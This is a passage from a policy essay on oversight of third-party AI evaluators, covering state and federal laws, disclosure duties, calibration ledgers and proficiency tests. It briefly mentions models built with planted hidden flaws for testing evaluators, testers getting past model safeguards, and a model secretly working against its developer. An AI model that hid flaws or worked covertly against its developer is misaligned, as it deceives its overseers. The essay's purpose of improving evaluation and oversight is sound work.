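Connecticut took a different approach in HB 5222, which it passed in May 2026. Its Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organisations for a pilot, according to a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Kalkar and colleagues report that the pilot is voluntary and that the organisations will assess AI systems against state standards. They also report that companies the organisations verify can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to look for a lenient verifier. Fathom, which campaigns for state-approved verifiers,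 calls Connecticut the first state to fully authorise and implement a pilot.

Connecticut also requires an outside review of the pilot, with recommendations. The reviewers could ask all the approved organisations to register the same few claims about each system they assess, then compare those claims with what happened. Five organisations won't produce enough data to rank them, but the state would learn whether registering such claims is practical before making the scheme permanent.

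The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees an emerging national standard for developer transparency in the new state laws. Evaluators have no comparable standard yet. Virginia's 2026 law only commissions a study of whether independent verification organizations would be useful.

### Bills and voluntary codes

The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses. Kalkar and colleagues' summary of the bill mentions no disclosure duties for those organisations. The bill also calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop evaluation frameworks and standards. Those standards could include a common format for recording verdicts, which would be much easier to agree on before the first assessments than after several years of incompatible reports.

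A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. It would also override some state AI laws, so evaluators' current duties under state law may not last. An Ohio bill would let the state revoke an evaluator's licence if its methods become obsolete. To apply that rule fairly, Ohio would need evidence of how well the methods work, such as the evaluator's track record.

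The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and the companies that sign it are developers, so it places no obligations on evaluators. When evaluators disclose how long they had with a model, they can still compare that time with the code's standard of 20 business days.

### What each requirement depends on

Evaluators can start disclosing without waiting for these laws, because they already have much of the information that California will require in 2029. The dates in the table are for an evaluator that starts in January 2027, and the later ones are rough estimates.

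| Requirement | What it depends on | Earliest realistic date | Who could check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest and sources of income | The evaluator's decision | Now | Its employees and clients; an overseer with access to its accounts |
| Scope, access and time | The evaluator's decision and its contract | The next report | The developer, which knows what access it gave |
| Summary of methods | The evaluator's decision and its contract | The next report | Outside researchers; an overseer that can open the files |
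| Log of corrections | The evaluator's decision, plus consent for confidential reports | Now, for published reports | Anyone who kept the original version |
| Notice of redactions and unanswered questions | A contract that allows it | The next contract | The developer; a third party that holds the full report |
| New ledger entries | The evaluator's decision, its contract, and outsiders willing to settle the claims | January 2027 | The third party that holds a copy of the ledger |
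| Results of proficiency tests | An outside provider with planted flaws | Late 2027 for an informal test; 2028 or later for an accredited one | The provider |
| Calibration record | Time and enough settled claims | End of 2028 for a first rough figure; end of 2031 for a useful one | Anyone with the public ledger |

Staufer and colleagues found that reports were weakest on disclosures such as who paid and how much access the evaluator had. These disclosures also need the least preparation. An evaluator already knows these facts, so a lack of scientific knowledge can't explain the omissions. Contracts may explain some of them, but a contract for one assessment rarely prevents an evaluator from publishing a general list of its funders and business ties.

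Some disclosures are easy to make but hard for outsiders to check. Outsiders can compare a correction with an archived copy of the original report, but they can't tell whether an evaluator has left a friendship or a side contract out of its conflict statement. The evaluator's own staff are most likely to know. AB 1405 will bar registered auditors from preventing employees from reporting suspected violations to certain officials, and from retaliating against those who do. The state will also run a page where people can report misconduct. An evaluator could adopt the same protections now by amending its employment contracts.

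Proficiency tests need someone outside the evaluator to run them. Kalkar and colleagues say that the criteria and institutions needed to accredit or certify AI evaluators don't exist yet. A government institute or a university could run an informal test sooner by building a few models with planted flaws and inviting evaluators to examine them. If each model took one person 1.5 to 3 months, as a builder of Anthropic's 2025 model estimated, ten models would take 15 to 30 person-months, which a small team could complete in 2027.

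### How long a calibration record takes

Suppose an evaluator completes 10 assessments a year and registers four claims with each, making 40 claims a year. If 20% of the first year's claims come true, chance alone could easily have moved that figure. Its standard error, the typical size of such a chance movement, is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 40) = 0.063,

or about 6 points. After four years and 160 claims, it falls to about 3 points. The 95% interval for the true rate is roughly 10% to 35% after one year, and 15% to 27% after four.

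For example, suppose the evaluator had given every claim a 10% probability and 20% came true. Seeing at least 8 of 40 claims come true would be suspicious, because this would happen to a well-calibrated evaluator only about 4% of the time, while at least 32 of 160 would be close to proof of miscalibration, because it would happen only about once in 9,000 times. The first year is also a poor test for this error, since an evaluator whose "10%" claims really come true 20% of the time would reach 8 out of 40 in only about 56% of years.

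In practice the evaluator will use several probabilities. If it divides its claims equally among 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, it will have only 40 claims at each level after four years, and will know as much about each level as the simpler evaluator knew after one year.

The calculation assumes that claims are independent, which is unlikely when four of them concern the same model. If the outcomes of claims from the same assessment have a correlation of 0.3, the 160 claims carry as much information as 84 independent ones. The standard error after four years is then about 4.4 points, and reducing it to 3.2 would take between seven and eight years. Registering more claims per assessment helps little. With 16 claims each instead of four, the standard error after the first year would fall from 8.7 points to 7.4, because the evaluator would still have examined just ten models.

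Claims also have to resolve before anyone can score them. If each takes a year, the evaluator that starts in January 2027 will have its first 40 results at the end of 2028 and all 160 at the end of 2031. Disputed claims will take longer.

Ten assessments a year may also be optimistic. Suppose the FRONTIER AI Act passed and covered five developers, each assessed twice a year, with the work split equally among five licensed evaluators. Each evaluator would complete two compulsory assessments a year and need 20 years to register 160 claims. By then, most of its record would concern models no longer in use. Compulsory audits alone wouldn't give evaluators meaningful track records. Legislators who want such records would also need proficiency tests, or a common set of claims that every evaluator answers about each major model, including models it didn't assess.

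### Phasing in duties and the risk of postponement

Kalkar and colleagues argue for introducing duties gradually as evaluation science matures. Under their proposal, a standards body would separate the criteria that evaluators can already verify from those that still lack reliable measurements. At first, the body that designates evaluators would check only their technical expertise, knowledge of the relevant field, and documented quality management. Once researchers had validated a method, using it would become a condition of designation.

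The case for this is fairly strong. If a law required calibration scores in 2027, they would come from the evaluators who had registered the easiest claims, and buyers might take those scores seriously. Premature technical standards could be worse, because evaluators would have to keep using a weak method after better ones appeared. Kalkar and colleagues also worry that evaluation will become a set of streamlined checklists without scientific rigour, and early mandates could encourage that.

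The California Chamber of Commerce made a related argument against AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, its representative told legislators that the bill was "premature" because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors, and that a registry without clear standards would breed distrust. A supporter called the bill "a good first step". The registry was a reasonable concern, since some buyers will treat a registration number as a mark of quality even though the state must publish a disclaimer. But the lack of standards is a poor reason to delay disclosure, because buyers who can't rely on a standard have more need to know who paid the evaluator and what it did.

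The main danger of phasing in requirements is that the later phases never come. Nobody has defined "mature", and evaluators with bad records would have reason to say the science wasn't ready. Developers who preferred lenient evaluators might agree.

As legislators revised California's laws, they weakened some requirements and delayed others. Earlier versions of AB 1405 would have made auditors enrol from January 2027, two years before the final date. Those versions also barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version of that bill required designated evaluators to report each year on whether existing evaluation resources and safeguards were adequate for observed and potential risks.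 The final law requires summaries of methods and changes to the evaluator's details.

The governor signed AB 1405 less than four months before the original start date, which explains some of the delay but not the weaker employment rule. Even if each change had good reasons, together they show how easily a duty can be weakened before it takes effect.

Evaluators can start recording their claims now, even if the requirements are phased in and nobody scores the claims for years. An evaluator that waits for California's registry to open in January 2029 won't have 160 settled claims until the end of 2033, and it can't reconstruct the missing years from memory. If each claim takes three hours to write, register and settle, recording 40 claims a year would take one person about three weeks.

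But the reply doesn't work for every claim. The evaluator has to fix the resolution rule when it records the claim, even if it scores the claim later. If that rule relies on an immature measurement, the claim may turn out to be worthless, as may have happened with Ajeya Cotra's January forecast of time horizons.

Evaluators should therefore start with claims that a public event or a second team's test can settle, such as whether outside testers will get past a model's safeguards within 90 days. Recording a probability that a model secretly works against its developer is much less useful if nobody can agree on what would prove it. In such cases, Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to disclose that no method is reliable enough. Evaluators could do that now, and it would be most useful while the science is immature.

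Legislators could reduce the risk of postponement by setting separate dates for recording and scoring. For example, a law could require new ledger entries from 2028 and published scores from 2032. Publication would go ahead by default, and the overseer could delay it by one year at a time only if it explained which measurement wasn't ready and what work would fix it.

### New and small evaluators

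A new evaluator has no track record and can't build one quickly. If buyers or regulators required several years of settled claims, newcomers couldn't get the work they needed to build that record. The field would be left to a few established evaluators, which would be especially harmful when developers already have so few to choose from.

But newcomers are already at a disadvantage today, when nobody has a proper record. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Large companies tend to call one of a few well-known evaluators. A good newcomer has little chance of displacing a famous evaluator if buyers choose by reputation, but it could do so by performing better on the same proficiency test. Established evaluators would also be starting without a record.

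Until it has results, a new evaluator should say so plainly:

> We began work in March 2027 and have completed three assessments, all passes. We know of no failures, but three results are too few to estimate our error rate. We have registered 12 claims, and outside judges will settle the first in June 2028. In a proficiency test in November 2027, we found 7 of 10 planted flaws and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 sound models. Our two lead evaluators previously worked at another evaluator, whose record is public.

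This statement keeps readers from mistaking a short history for a clean record. If 10% of models are dangerous, there is about a 73% chance that none of the three the evaluator passed was dangerous, in which case the evaluator had nothing to miss. The proficiency test is much more informative, although a result of 7 out of 10 is still compatible with a true detection rate from about 35% to 93%. Readers can also see from the statement when to come back for more evidence.

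The sentence about previous employers guards against an evaluator with a bad record closing, reopening under a new name, and truthfully saying that the new firm has no record. Audit reports in Illinois must list the personnel involved, which will help outsiders notice when this happens. If the people listed signed off several faulty audits at another firm, a buyer can ask what has changed.

A new evaluator can start a ledger before it has clients. It can use released models like any other customer, register claims about them, and answer the same questions as established evaluators. It would have less access than they do, so its forecasts might be worse, but it would have a dated record that no contract could require it to keep secret. It could also join a larger team. Kalkar and colleagues would let a group of evaluators share an assignment if one of them remained accountable for it. The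 ledger should then list everyone who contributed to the verdict, or the subcontractors will have no record of their own.

Small evaluators also have fewer people to handle the paperwork. Kalkar and colleagues suggest adjusting the requirements to an evaluator's size. A small evaluator could then meet its quality-management duty with detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations instead of a compliance team. They also suggest spending part of a compulsory fund, paid for by companies that develop or use AI, on open grants for proficiency tests, training and shared methods. These grants would help small evaluators most, but legislators would first have to create the fund.

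Small evaluators should have lighter requirements, but the most important ones should still apply to them. A two-person firm that gets 80% of its income from one developer has a greater conflict of interest than a large firm that gets 5% from each of twenty. The small firm could disclose its largest client's share of its income in a few minutes. It could reasonably get more time to publish detailed methods, or register two claims per assessment instead of four.

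California's rules may unintentionally favour large accountancy firms over small AI specialists, because licensed accountants can satisfy AB 1405's rules on audit reports and independence largely by following their own profession's standards. This avoids duplication, and accountants have long experience of documenting evidence and managing conflicts of interest. But an accountancy licence doesn't show that its holder can find a hidden flaw in a language model. Buyers should ask an accountancy firm for the same proficiency results as any other evaluator, and a firm with none should make the same "no record yet" statement.

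Fear of lawsuits could discourage small evaluators from disclosing their mistakes. Fathom reports that nobody has settled who is liable when a system passes an evaluation and then causes harm, and that this uncertainty deters people from entering the field. A published list of mistakes could help someone sue the evaluator that made them, and a small firm might not survive one expensive case. The immunity in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act draft would remove much of that fear, but it would also protect evaluators that hid honest mistakes. A better law would limit liability for a mistake only if the evaluator had published a correction promptly after discovering it.
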